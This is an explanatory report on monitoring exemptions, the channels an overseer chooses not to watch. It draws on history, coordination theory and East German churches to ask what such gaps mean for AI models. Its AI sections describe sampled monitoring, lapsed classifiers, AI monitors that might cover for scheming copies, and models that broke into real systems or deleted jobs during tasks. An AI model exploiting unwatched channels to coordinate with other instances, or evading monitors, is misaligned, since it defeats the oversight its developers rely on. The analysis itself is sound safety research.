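# What Watched Groups Have Coordinated Through Monitoring Exemptions, and What This Implies for AI Models

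## What a monitoring exemption is, and why the question arises for AI

A monitoring exemption is a contact, place or record that an overseer knows about and has chosen not to watch, or to watch less closely than everything around it. The overseer can be a state, a prison, a regulator, an employer or a company that runs AI models. The watched group is whoever lives or works under the overseer's routine observation. Many prisons listen to inmates' phone calls but not their calls to lawyers. Governments that broke up political meetings have let congregations gather for worship. People have sometimes used such exemptions to plan things the overseer would have stopped, and there is enough history of this to study. The history for AI is much shorter. AI companies watch much of what their models write and do but deliberately leave some of it unwatched, and nobody yet has much experience of what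 a model with hidden aims could do in the unwatched part.

For example, an employer reads the email on its system to look for fraud or leaked secrets, but does not open messages between a worker and a union representative or the company doctor. The software could open those messages as easily as any others, but the employer has decided against it and has normally told the staff so.

British employers make such decisions under rules enforced by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator. In a survey by the ICO (2023), 19% of the public believed that a current or former employer had monitored them, and a quarter of those people said the monitoring covered emails, files, calls or messages. In *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers*, the ICO asks employers whether there are lines of communication they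 "will not monitor", and gives emails to trade union representatives as its example. The ICO explains why in *Data protection and monitoring workers*. A bank that monitors all its email to catch fraud may well pick up messages to union representatives and occupational health staff, and the law gives extra protection to information about union membership and health. The bank may still collect these messages if it has a specific justification, so the employer has to decide whether to exempt them.

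Exemptions also come in degrees. An employer can leave the content of calls unmonitored and still keep a contact record of who called whom and when. The ICO describes a recruitment agency that suspects its workers of passing commercial secrets to a competitor. The agency uses itemised call records to narrow down the suspects, and only then monitors them more closely. In another ICO example, workers may use company cars privately and can switch off the trackers outside working hours. This difference matters a lot in a later investigation, because the agency can tell whom to question, while the car owner has no tracker data for a weekend when the driver switched the tracker off.

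### Gaps nobody noticed, and monitoring that fails

An overseer also has blind spots it did not grant. Suppose the same employer adopts a new chat program and forgets to connect it to the system that reviews email. Staff can now write to each other unobserved, though no one decided to allow it. Or suppose the review software crashes in March and the security team doesn't notice until June. To a worker, the union mailbox, the forgotten chat program and the crashed software may all seem the same, since in each case the employer doesn't read the messages.

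Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a monitoring failure of the same kind as crashed software. It runs classifiers, programs that screen exchanges and block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the classifiers were off for contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's disclosure, the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. That probably helps explain why the gap lasted eleven months. Anthropic still had transcripts, and when it later used a model to review them, it found no evidence of concerning misuse.

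Watched people can rely on a monitoring exemption in a way that they cannot rely on other blind spots. Workers whose union mail is exempt know that it is private, expect it to stay private, and can each assume that the others know this too. An unnoticed gap is usable only after someone discovers it, and the discoverer cannot tell others without some risk that the overseer hears. If monitoring fails without either side noticing, people go on behaving as though somebody were reading. Closing an exemption, unlike repairing broken software, takes away something that the overseer gave for a reason, and that reason usually still holds.

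Real cases do not always fit neatly into one category. AI companies put their models through evaluations, tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally used automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. It says the company's monitoring work "missed" evaluations. Anthropic knew that it was sampling, so the unreviewed transcripts fit the definition of an exemption. But "missed" is also fair, because the company had not appreciated how much danger they might contain. Overseers probably grant many exemptions in this half-deliberate way, and it seems more useful to ask what the overseer knew than what it intended.

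The same episode shows the difference between keeping records and reading them. During some of those evaluations, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, about three months passed before anyone noticed the first of these break-ins, which dated from April 2026. The company started checking its old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic could go back to the transcripts because it had kept them, whereas an overseer that had agreed not to keep records would have needed other evidence.

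### Why overseers grant exemptions

Most exemptions rest on one or more of four reasons.

- Rights. The law or common decency protects some contacts whatever the overseer would like to know, and messages about a worker's health are an obvious case.
- Cost. Reading everything takes more people, money or computing power than the overseer wants to spend, so it reads a part. rud.is reports that Anthropic's automated monitors cover some of its internal traffic in full and sample other traffic only lightly, and that people then look at a small selection of what the monitors find.
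- The needs of the work itself. Some work goes badly, or cannot go on at all, under the usual watch. A client will not speak frankly to a lawyer while the prosecutor listens.
- A political bargain. The overseer leaves an institution alone because fighting it would cost more than tolerating it, or because the institution offers something in return, such as keeping its members quiet.

AI companies have their own version of the third reason. Anthropic's generally released models have classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited hacking work. Outside testers who measure a model's hacking ability get versions with reduced safeguards because, Anthropic explains, the measurement would otherwise be inaccurate. Removing a filter is different from ending monitoring, and an overseer can do either without the other. Anthropic now asks these testers to continuously monitor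 the model's thinking, actions and network traffic themselves.

The reasons overlap. An employer may leave union mail alone both out of respect for the law and because a dispute with the union would be expensive. It helps to know which reason matters most, because that affects how long the exemption is likely to last. If the employer skips certain messages only because reading them takes too many hours, the exemption will shrink as soon as reading becomes easy, and AI models that read transcripts are making it easy. A right to confidential medical advice does not weaken when eavesdropping becomes easier, and if anything it then needs more defending.

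### Agents, instances, logs and scheming models

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as an answer or a piece of code. Most current models learned to do this from large amounts of data, without a programmer spelling out each step. An AI agent is a system, usually with a model at its core, that can use tools, create files, take actions on the web and hand parts of a job to other agents. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the field that over 100 experts worked on, defines an agent by its ability to carry out complex tasks with little or no human oversight.

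An instance is one running copy of a model. When a thousand customers question the same model at once, the company may be running a thousand instances. They share the same training, but each works on its own task and does not automatically see what the others are doing. Anthropic runs its hacking evaluations "many thousands of times", so even testing one model involves many instances. A watched group of AIs may therefore be many copies of one model or a mixture of models from different companies. Bengio and colleagues define collusion as secret cooperation towards shared goals, typically at the expense of others, and their definition already includes AI agents.

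A log is the stored record of what a model received, wrote and did, and an overseer can use it to check how an outcome came about. In one incident recounted on rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started further agents, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents from the damage. The company believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. That may well be right, but the company acknowledges that it cannot confirm this because it has no log to check.

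AI companies review some of what their models write and do, but never all of it with the same care. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system that reviews the sessions of OpenAI's own coding agents after they end. One of the company's models checks the agents' tool use and internal reasoning for conduct that conflicts with what the user wanted or breaks internal security rules, and passes suspicious cases to people. Other checks work while the agent is still running. Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic has had a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

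In both arrangements AI does much of the monitoring, which few historical overseers had to consider. A reader commenting on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, OpenAI's account of its system, worried that if the newest model ever started to scheme, a copy of it assigned to monitor the others might deliberately not report them. A prison that recruited its guards from among the prisoners would face a similar risk.

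In this report, a scheming model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides this from them. Misalignment is the broader term for an AI's tendency to act against human intentions or values, whether or not it hides this. A misaligned model might do the wrong thing in plain view, where people can notice and correct it. Developers test models for possible scheming, but these tests have become harder to interpret because, as Bengio and colleagues note, models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

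Exemptions matter to this possibility because a model that hides its aims has to keep hiding them wherever somebody may be looking, and an exemption is a place where the overseer has decided not to look, or to look only now and then. The definition doesn't settle whether a model could do much with such a place, or whether several instances could do more than one could.

### Two questions for the historical cases

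History is useful here because overseers have watched many human groups closely, left part of their lives alone, and sometimes found out later what went on there. Many of the watched people were resisting injustice, including enslaved people who planned revolts at religious gatherings and East Germans who organised against a dictatorship in churches. Others, such as prisoners who ran gangs from their cells or traders who kept their messages from a regulator, deserve much less sympathy. The comparison with AI concerns how monitoring works, specifically what can pass through an exemption and how much of it the overseer can see. It does not imply that any group was right or wrong, or liken AI models to enslaved people or the companies that monitor them to slaveholders.

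Two questions apply to each case. What did the group coordinate through the exemption? And would it have happened without the exemption?

Coordination means that several people act on a shared plan, or that each acts because they expect the others to. Proof that people met or wrote to each other is not enough to show this. Workers coordinate when they use their messages to the union to agree on a strike date, but not when they only complain about pay. In a historical case, comparable evidence would be an agreed signal, a division of tasks, or an instruction that can be shown to have passed from one person to another through the exempt contact.

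It is harder to tell what would have happened without the exemption, because nobody observed that. Suppose the workers did arrange their strike through the union mail, but most of them also drink in the same pub on Fridays. Without the exemption, the strike would probably still have taken place, perhaps a week later or with fewer people. If they worked alone in different cities and had no other private way to reach each other, the strike may not have happened without it. Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They use "marginal risk" to mean the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The risk of an exemption is likewise the risk it adds to that of the channels the group already has.

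Evidence on whether an exemption enabled coordination can come from what the group did after the overseer closed it, from a similar group that never had one, or from the other channels the participants used at the time. None of this evidence is conclusive. For example, overseers tend to close exemptions when they are already alarmed, and they usually tighten several other controls in the same month, so a drop in coordination afterwards could have any of several causes.

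The surviving records are also skewed toward plots that overseers discovered, or thought they had. Much of what historians know about secret planning comes from trials, informers and official inquiries, and the overseers involved sometimes had an interest in making the plot look large. Planning that went unnoticed and came to nothing left few papers, and hardly anyone wrote reports on prayer meetings where people only prayed or legal visits where a prisoner discussed an appeal. A list of known plots can therefore show that people have used a kind of exemption to coordinate, but not how often, because the number of harmless uses is almost always missing.

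## What a group needs in order to act together

Workers who all want to strike may still never do it. Each has to find out which colleagues would join and which would tell the manager, and then they have to agree on a day. If they work at several sites, somebody must tell the other sites what was decided, and if the company dismisses the organiser a week before the strike, somebody must take over. A monitoring exemption might help with some of this but not the rest, so it makes sense to separate coordination into six tasks.

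- Building trust. People need to know who would join them and who would report them before they say anything that could get them punished. This usually takes repeated contact over months.
- Sharing information. Members compare what each of them has seen, such as pay slips, guard rotas or news from another town.
- Agreeing on a plan. Everyone may be angry and well informed and still disagree about whether to act on Monday or Thursday. Somebody has to propose a plan and the others have to accept it.
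- Creating common knowledge. Everyone has to know the plan, know that the others know it, and so on.
- Carrying instructions over distance. A group spread over several places needs a person or a channel that can cross between them.
- Lasting through arrests or turnover. Contacts and skills have to survive the loss of the people who held them.

Different exemptions help with different tasks. A prisoner could use a confidential visit from a lawyer to send an instruction to another city, but the visit wouldn't show two hundred prisoners that the others are ready to refuse work. A weekly religious service could show them that, though it would be a poor way to reach another city. Some actions need only a few of the tasks; a riot that lasts an hour, for example, doesn't need a successor to its leader.

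### How one person can decide the outcome

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), gives the standard model of how individual willingness adds up to group action. A person's threshold is the number or share of others they would have to see acting before they joined in, so someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone. Thresholds differ because some people have more to gain, or less to lose, than others. Granovetter mostly uses riots as his example, because each rioter's risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but the model also applies to strikes, voting and walking out of a boring lecture.

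Suppose 100 people are standing in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, then the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join because everybody else would be waiting to see at least two people act.

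Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Everyone whose threshold has been reached joins in the next round, so r(t+1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the first crowd, 1% are rioting after the first window breaks and 2% have thresholds of 1% or lower, so the riot grows. In the second crowd, 1% are also rioting, but only they have thresholds of 1% or lower, so the riot stops growing.

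The result also holds for a less artificial set of thresholds. Granovetter tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25 and varied only the standard deviation. When it was below about 12.2, no more than about six people rioted. Just above that, nearly all 100 did. Granovetter could explain the jump mathematically but saw no obvious sociological reason for it.

An overseer can easily misread events like these. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching one deranged troublemaker, although the two crowds differ by one person. Similarly, when one inmate refuses to work and nobody follows, a hundred others might each have been waiting for slightly more people to refuse first, though the prison governor might reasonably conclude that the prison has only one malcontent.

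Whether people reach their thresholds depends on what they see, so changing what they see can have the same effect as changing who is in the crowd. If a wall in the first crowd keeps the person with threshold 1 from seeing the window-breaker, that person stays put, and so does everyone else, since they all need to see at least two rioters. In the second crowd, the two people with thresholds of 2 might talk privately beforehand and promise each other to join if anybody starts. When the window breaks, each would count the window-breaker and the friend, and both would join. With three people rioting, the person with threshold 3 would follow, then the rest one after another, so a single unwatched conversation would have produced a riot of a hundred people instead of one. The same conversation would have added only two people in a crowd whose thresholds were mostly above 50, and an overseer rarely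 knows which kind of crowd it has.

Friendships can draw people into a riot or keep them out. Granovetter considers a person who will join once half the crowd is rioting and who gives one friend as much weight as two strangers. If 48 of 100 people are rioting, this person would stay out if they had no friends there. But if they have 20 friends in the crowd and 15 are rioting, the rioters count as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Friends who stand still have the opposite effect. If a person with a threshold of 1% has 20 friends in the crowd and the only rioter is a stranger, that rioter counts as 1 out of 120, or less than 1%. The second person therefore doesn't join, and the riot stops at one. When Granovetter's colleagues simulated friendships in the crowd where everyone would otherwise have rioted, the most common result in most versions was a single rioter.

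Chance also matters. Suppose a city's residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99%, and each crowd is a random 100 of them. About half of the crowds will produce one rioter or none, because nobody with a threshold of 0, or nobody with a threshold of 1%, is in the crowd.

The simple model assumes that everybody can see everybody else. This is seldom true of a closely watched group, since keeping people apart is one of the first things an overseer does. The model probably also exaggerates how fragile collective action is, because one missing person matters most when people stick rigidly to their thresholds, which real people don't do. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group, and so easier to predict. The likely reason is that somebody occasionally joins slightly early and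 fills the gap where the chain would otherwise have stopped.

### What people hide from each other

Granovetter's model takes people's willingness to act as given and assumes that others can see what they do. Under a repressive overseer, behaviour may be a poor guide to willingness. In *Now out of Never*, the economist Timur Kuran (1991) distinguishes private preferences, what people want, from public preferences, what they let others see. Kuran argues that East Europeans who disliked their governments hid it so well that they misled one another, and themselves, about the chances of an uprising. Governments that most people privately despised therefore looked invincible. Once enough people lost their fear of speaking, opposition could grow very quickly, and the revolutions of 1989 surprised both the participants and the leaders they overthrew. Researchers have since used that year's Leipzig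 demonstrations to test threshold models.

In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran also says that people dislike falsifying their preferences and that doing so burdens them, though how much varies with the person and the setting. A person who has pretended for years may therefore need only modest encouragement to stop.

People can also be badly wrong about what others believe without living under a dictatorship. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2001) gives the example of a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72% believed that most white people in their area did.

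If Kuran is right, an exemption could be dangerous to an overseer even if nobody used it to plan anything. People who merely complained to each other in an unwatched room would learn that others shared their view, and each would then expect more people to join them in open opposition. This explanation is much easier to apply after a revolution than before one, because people hide the private opinions that would reveal the danger.

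### Why a gathering does what private messages cannot

Everyone in a group can know something without the group being able to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive for a class knowing that the teacher will be late. This is mutual knowledge, and each student may think that nobody else has heard. If one of them announces it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit.

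Chwe argues that this difference decides whether people can solve a coordination problem, a situation in which each person wants to take part only if others do. A protester who has received a message about Monday's march wants to know whether others have received it. The others have the same worry, so the protester also needs to know whether they are confident about everybody else. Similarly, an email copied openly to ten people shows each of them who else has it, but if they are blind-copied, each has to guess.

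Chwe uses a group of four people to show how much the pattern of contact can matter. Each will act if at least three of the four do, and each tells their contacts so. In what Chwe calls the square, each person talks to two neighbours but not to the person opposite. Everyone therefore knows of three willing people, counting themselves, but nobody acts, because my neighbour's decision also depends on the person opposite me, about whom I know nothing. In the kite, three people all talk to each other and the fourth talks to only one of them. Each of the three knows that the other two have heard from each other, so those three act. Both arrangements have four links, so an overseer who only counted contacts could not tell them apart, but a full contact record would show that three people in the kite all talk to each other.

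This is why a meeting of three can achieve more than a longer chain of private conversations. A meeting also saves people from reasoning through the layers one by one, which they do badly. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) points out that people coordinating in ordinary life never reach perfect common knowledge and rely on rough substitutes, such as meeting face to face to declare their willingness.

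Experiments support this. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) describes earlier studies in which participants imagined being hunters who could catch large prey together or small prey alone. Participants were more willing to try for the large prey when they learned of it from a smoke signal visible to everyone than from a series of one-way messages. In the paper's own experiments, people read stories about two characters and judged what each believed about the other's beliefs. When the characters had openly witnessed an event together, readers were on average 87.7% confident that the characters knew about it and still 72.5% confident about beliefs nested six layers deep.

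Readers also sometimes overestimated what the characters could justifiably believe about each other's knowledge. When only one character knew that the other had learned of the event, readers still judged beliefs of unlimited depth to be justified 23.3% of the time. A conspirator could make the same mistake and, after a few encouraging private conversations, count on support that nobody had promised.

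Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Chwe describes a radio soap opera that seemed to influence villagers only when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings, where each listener knew that others were hearing it. Governments appear to understand this effect. After Egypt's attempt to raise the price of bread in 1977 set off major riots, the government gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Chwe observes that anyone could notice a smaller loaf without being sure how many others had noticed.

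Chwe discusses Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a 1791 prison design with cells in a circle around a central inspection tower. Bentham placed a chapel above the inspector's lodge so that prisoners could attend services from their cells, without the usual contact with each other. He expected this to prevent crowding, quarrels and "plottings to escape". If prisoners could see into the tower, however, they would all see at the same time that a guard had fallen asleep, and each would know that the others had seen it. Bentham planned blinds and smoked glass to block their view. Stateville prison in Illinois built a round cell house with an open tower, and its long-serving warden Joseph Ragen, who knew that every prisoner could see when the guard's back was turned, posted extra guards elsewhere.

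Common knowledge only helps people act together if they would join once they knew others would. If each person would rather stay at home and let the others take the risk, holding more meetings won't help. The group then needs a way to reward those who take part or punish those who don't, and enough trust in its members to organise that.

### The claim that protected places breed resistance

If a gathering is so useful, a place where the overseer doesn't listen should be valuable to a group with something to hide. The political scientist James Scott developed the best-known version of this idea in *Domination and the arts of resistance* (1990). Peasants, slaves, labourers and prisoners feign deference in front of the people who have power over them. Scott calls this performance the public transcript, and what they say when those people can't hear them the hidden transcript.

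Privacy is a matter of degree. Dissident Voice (2022), in a summary of Scott's book, ranks an enslaved person's audiences from a harsh master, through white people with no direct authority and slaves of the same master, to close friends and immediate family. People speak most freely in places that surveillance and punishment can hardly reach, when everyone present is a close confidant who has lived under the same kind of domination. That shared experience gives them something to talk about. An exemption can provide the place but not the trust or the shared experience, so people in a chapel full of strangers or suspected informers might be nearly as guarded as they are outside.

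In an article on everyday resistance, Scott suggests that subordinate groups may prefer quiet methods, such as pilfering or working slowly, to open revolt because they know they are under surveillance and have learned to be cautious. If these methods achieve much the same result at far less risk, choosing them is sensible. They also need little coordination, since thousands of people can each work slowly without meeting or agreeing on a date. An overseer who looks only for conspiracies may therefore overlook most of the opposition it faces.

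In *Free Spaces*, the historian Sara Evans and the political theorist Harry Boyte (1986) made a related claim about American democratic movements. They used the term "free spaces" for community settings between private life and large institutions, such as Black churches, women's associations and some union halls. People there ran their own affairs, learned to speak in public and came to believe they could change things. Evans and Boyte put more weight than Scott on skills and self-respect, and less on secrecy. They mostly describe how these settings built trust and prepared people to lead, which an overseer might not recognise as a threat even if it heard every word.

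Some evidence suggests that groups secure places to resist for themselves, although both theories can sound as if somebody else supplies the place and resistance then grows in it. In a passage that Scott quotes and Chwe repeats, the historian Lawrence Goodwyn describes how workers at the Cegielski railway works in Poland prepared for the Solidarity movement by talking on trains and buses, at lunch and in remote parts of the plant. Goodwyn insists that this space "was not a gift". Flaherty (2023), in *Creating and Maintaining Free Spaces in the Radical Left*, reached a similar conclusion after long fieldwork with a radical left-libertarian movement in Sweden. Its activists treated such settings as something to win, and when somebody broke the shared norms, they repaired the damage by recommitting to those norms. In this report's terms, the Polish workers used blind spots they had found themselves,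 not an exemption.

### Polletta's objections

The sociologist Francesca Polletta argued in *"Free Spaces" in Collective Action* (1999) that the idea of free spaces explains much less than its supporters think. Her first objection is that the term lumps together three kinds of structure that do different things.

Transmovement structures are networks of activists whose ties span regions, organisations and sometimes generations. The Highlander Folk School in Tennessee, which trained labour and later civil rights organisers, is an example. Such networks are good at noticing political openings and passing on experience, but they often lack a mass following. Indigenous structures are institutions that a community already has for other purposes, such as a Black church in the American South. Their members know each other well, so they can recruit many people quickly, but they tend to have few ties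 to outsiders, so news of a distant opportunity may reach them late. Prefigurative structures are groups whose members try to practise among themselves the equality they want in society, as the women-only groups of the women's liberation movement did. They can produce new identities and demands, though outsiders may find them hard to join.

The claim that "free spaces" cause protest is therefore too vague to test. It might mean that protest needs a training school, a congregation or a discussion group, and an overseer would deal with each very differently. The claim also becomes circular if historians call a church a free space because a movement came out of it, but don't use the term for a nearby church that produced none. Free spaces will then always seem to produce movements.

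Polletta also doubts that private places are scarce, since people who want to criticise the powerful can nearly always find somewhere to do it, even if only a kitchen or a field. If almost every oppressed group has somewhere to talk but few rebel, having such a place cannot explain why some groups rebel and others don't.

Another objection is that the close-knit, isolated circles that Scott's second condition seems to favour can deter people from acting as easily as encourage them. Everyone in such a circle hears the same news from the same people, and members habitually defer to respected figures, who often have something to lose. Polletta argues that outsiders with weak ties to the community, meaning acquaintances rather than close friends, often matter more, because they bring information and tactics and are less bound by local obligations.

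Polletta's case is Mississippi in the early 1960s. Black Mississippians had their own churches and other institutions long before the civil rights movement became strong there. Many ministers and other established figures kept their distance from the movement at first, because white opponents could burn a church or ruin its minister. Much of the impetus came from organisers of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), a young civil rights organisation, and many of them were newcomers to the towns where they worked. Ella Baker, a veteran organiser with contacts across the South, connected Robert Moses, who came from New York, with the local activist Amzie Moore. SNCC workers then sought out people whom the existing leadership had often passed over, including sharecroppers and teenagers. Meetings took place in churches, but often only after organisers had persuaded somebody to open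 the doors. On Polletta's reading, these outside connections explain more about when and how protest began than the shelter of local institutions does.

The argument is strong on timing, because the churches had been there all along and so cannot by themselves explain a sudden change. It is weaker as proof that the churches were dispensable, because organisers still needed somewhere to hold a mass meeting and a kitchen holds perhaps ten people.

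Other evidence from Mississippi favours close ties. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied volunteers for the 1964 Freedom Summer project, which brought mostly white students from elsewhere to help register Black voters. Chwe reports that volunteers with a strong tie to another potential participant were more likely to take part, while weak ties made no difference. But in a later analysis by McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen, the effect of strong ties disappeared once they also accounted for membership of organisations. Chwe suggests that strong ties and membership may both indicate that a person belongs to a group whose members all know that the others want to take part.

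These findings conflict less than they seem to. Weak ties spread news quickly because a person's acquaintances mostly don't know each other. Strong ties are slower, but close friends tend to know each other, so each knows what the others have heard, as in Chwe's kite. Weak ties are therefore best for spreading information and instructions, and strong ties for building trust and common knowledge. Polletta is probably right about how an opportunity reaches a town, and McAdam's data are better evidence about who takes part.

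### What each view predicts when an exemption closes

The two views have different implications for an overseer considering whether to close an exemption. If Scott is right that opposition takes shape in sheltered places, closing the exemption should prevent action, or at least delay it for a long time, provided that people cannot easily find another shelter. If Polletta is right, closing it will often fail, because people will talk somewhere else, such as a kitchen, and whether they act will depend on contacts and opportunities that the closure did not affect.

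The six tasks make the prediction more specific. Closing the only large gathering could destroy common knowledge even if every private conversation continued somewhere else, because a hundred people talking in ten separate kitchens can't see that all the others have heard the same thing. Closing it would do little to stop a plan that three people could carry out. Banning a messenger, such as a lawyer who takes messages out of a prison, should hinder a group spread over several cities far more than one that shares a cell block.

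How the overseer closes an exemption could matter too. If guards lock a chapel on a Sunday morning in front of the whole congregation, everyone sees it and knows the others saw it, so the grievance becomes common knowledge, much as it did when Egypt's government openly raised the price of bread. Restricting the chapel gradually would avoid such a public event, but it would give worshippers more time to find another place to meet.

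Scott's view gains support if a group stops acting for years after an overseer closes one exemption but leaves its members' other private contacts largely intact. If the same people resume within a few weeks by meeting in someone's home, the exemption was convenient but not necessary.

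## Churches in East Germany: a tolerated and infiltrated meeting place

The German Democratic Republic (GDR), the communist state that governed East Germany from 1949 to 1990, allowed no legal opposition, and its secret police, the Stasi, kept informers throughout society. But the ruling party, the SED, let the Protestant churches run most of their own affairs, and in the 1980s nearly all the country's dissident groups met in churches. The Stasi had informers in the churches too and knew the leading dissidents by name. Even so, a weekly prayer meeting in Leipzig grew into the marches that helped bring down the government in the autumn of 1989.

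### What the state allowed the churches

The churches were too big to abolish easily. Ramet reports in *Protestantism in East Germany, 1949-1989* that the main Protestant church claimed about 6.4 million members in 1986, less than half the 1946 figure. The church still had over 7,000 parishes and ran 44 hospitals.

On 6 March 1978 Erich Honecker, the head of the party and the state, received Bishop Albrecht Schönherr and other church leaders. *Ten Years On* (Schönherr, 1988) denies that the two sides struck a bargain that day. Officials had already spent months on practical matters, such as pastoral work in prisons and old people's homes, state insurance for long-serving church employees, and church programmes on radio and television. Schönherr still lived in the GDR when he wrote this and may have chosen his words carefully. The church historian Albrecht-Birkner (2018) writes that the two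 sides did negotiate concessions, and that the Stasi used the meeting for its own purposes.

An *Editorial* (1978) in a journal on religion in communist countries listed further concessions. They included permission for 55 new churches in two years, after ten in the previous twenty years, and an assurance that discrimination against Christian children would end. Ramet found that the discrimination continued until the SED's rule ended.

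The state also gained. Oestreicher (1978) pointed out in *Postscript* that the church in West Germany would pay for most of the building work, which brought in hard currency. Ramet suggests that Honecker also wanted good relations before compulsory pre-military training began in schools that September, since the training was certain to anger church members. Church leaders described their church as a "church in socialism", and Schönherr wrote that it must not see itself as a rallying-point for opposition.

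None of these terms covered dissident groups, which relied on more ordinary privileges. Citizens had to register any "large" gathering in advance, which Ramet says could mean a regular meeting of half a dozen people. Only church activities were exempt. Officials could censor the church newspapers because state presses printed them, but a church needed no permission to print a bulletin "for internal use only".

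*The Role of the Lutheran Church in the Democratic Movement*, by the civil rights activist Wollenberger, describes how people used these privileges. They produced the first independent newspapers on church duplicating machines and opened libraries in church rooms that lent Western publications unavailable in state libraries. Delegates from the groups met every year, and a peace workshop in Berlin each June drew thousands of visitors. By the mid-1980s the groups were in regular contact across the country. The churches therefore helped them build trust, share information and pass plans between distant groups, although much of the activity there consisted of seminars and discussion.

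Because the state tolerated no other meeting places, very different people met together in churches. Ramet estimates that 30–50% of the members of the groups that met there were not Christians. When some punks asked a Berlin church for a room in 1987, the church turned them down, but a peace group that already met there let them join. *Re-Conceptualizing Religious Space in the German Democratic Republic* (Kuhnle, 2006) argues that the SED unintentionally created a united opposition in this way. If opposition had been legal, Marxists and theologians might never have worked together.

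### What the Stasi knew, and what it tried

On 1 June 1989, the Stasi reported that it knew of about 160 opposition groups, almost all of them embedded in Protestant church structures or making extensive use of church resources (*Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition*, translated by German History in Documents and Images). Most worked on peace, the environment or the Third World, and more than ten existed to coordinate others. The Stasi counted about 2,500 participants, including those on the fringes. Some 600 of them sat on leading bodies, and about 60 formed what the Stasi called the "hard core". The report names several of the 60, including the pastors Rainer Eppelmann, Hans-Jochen Tschiche and Christoph Wonneberger.

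The Stasi had an interest in blaming the groups on Western governments and journalists, and its report does so at length. The report's numbers are more believable than that explanation. Ramet estimates that the peace groups had 2,000 to 5,000 activists in 1983 and perhaps ten times as many sympathisers, whom the Stasi left out of its total.

The report also concedes that efforts to reduce the number of groups had failed. As many new groups formed as the authorities dissolved. Eight new peace circles, eight environmental groups and seven regional branches of a church working circle formed in 1988 alone.

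Open force could make things worse for the state. In November 1987, Stasi officers raided the environmental library at the Zion Church in Berlin at night and arrested four of its staff. Supporters held a vigil in the church, the international media followed it closely, and the authorities released the prisoners after four days. The raid gave people across the country a shared grievance at the same time. According to the history site dissidenten.eu, the 1989 movements began growing no later than this raid.

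Infiltration worked better two months later. The police arrested nine leading dissidents around an official rally in Berlin, and congregations in 30 towns held services for them every evening. But the prisoners were in solitary confinement, and their lawyer, Wolfgang Schnur, who later turned out to be a Stasi agent, gave them a false picture of the situation outside. The prisoners agreed to emigrate, and Wollenberger says that the movement took a long time to recover.

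Historians disagree about how far the Stasi controlled the church. *Protestantism and Protest* (Kimmey, 2012) describes one camp that sees a church giving people room to organise, and another that sees a hierarchy infiltrated from the top down until it was little more than an instrument of the state. Kimmey's own study of rural parishes places most church members between opposition and collaboration. The two views may both be partly true, since a bishop's office could cooperate with the Stasi while people in a parish hall under its authority copied a banned newsletter.

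### Mondays in Leipzig

The prayers for peace at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig began in 1982. The theologian Richard Schröder writes in *Die Nikolaikirche und die Friedensgebete* (2014) that the founders wanted a service in the city centre, after working hours, and on a Monday because that was the pastors' day off. Seven people came to the first prayer, eleven to the second and thirteen to the third.

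In November 1983, about 50 young people left the church after the prayer and sat in a circle on the market square with candles. They carried no placards and chanted nothing. Courts sentenced six of them to up to two years in prison. The state evidently let people say things inside the church that it punished them for even hinting at outside.

By 1988 the political groups that helped run the prayers had little interest in worship. The state held the superintendent, Friedrich Magirius, and the pastor, Christian Führer, responsible for everything that happened in their church. That summer Magirius barred the groups from planning the services. At the next prayer some members of the groups tried to read out a protest, but Magirius switched off the microphone and the organ drowned them out until they shut off its motor.

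Schröder credits Magirius and Führer with never cancelling or moving a Monday prayer in eight years, despite heavy pressure. But the political scientist Gareth Dale writes in *Of ‘Raisins’ and ‘Yeast’* that they gave in to pressure to cancel the prayers in 1988, and that opposition members resisted. In both accounts, the state tried to control the meetings through their hosts rather than sending police to lock the doors.

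People who had applied to leave the country began coming to the Monday prayers in large numbers after they saw that the state had expelled dissidents in Berlin. Dale says they were the first to turn the prayers into protests, in early 1989.

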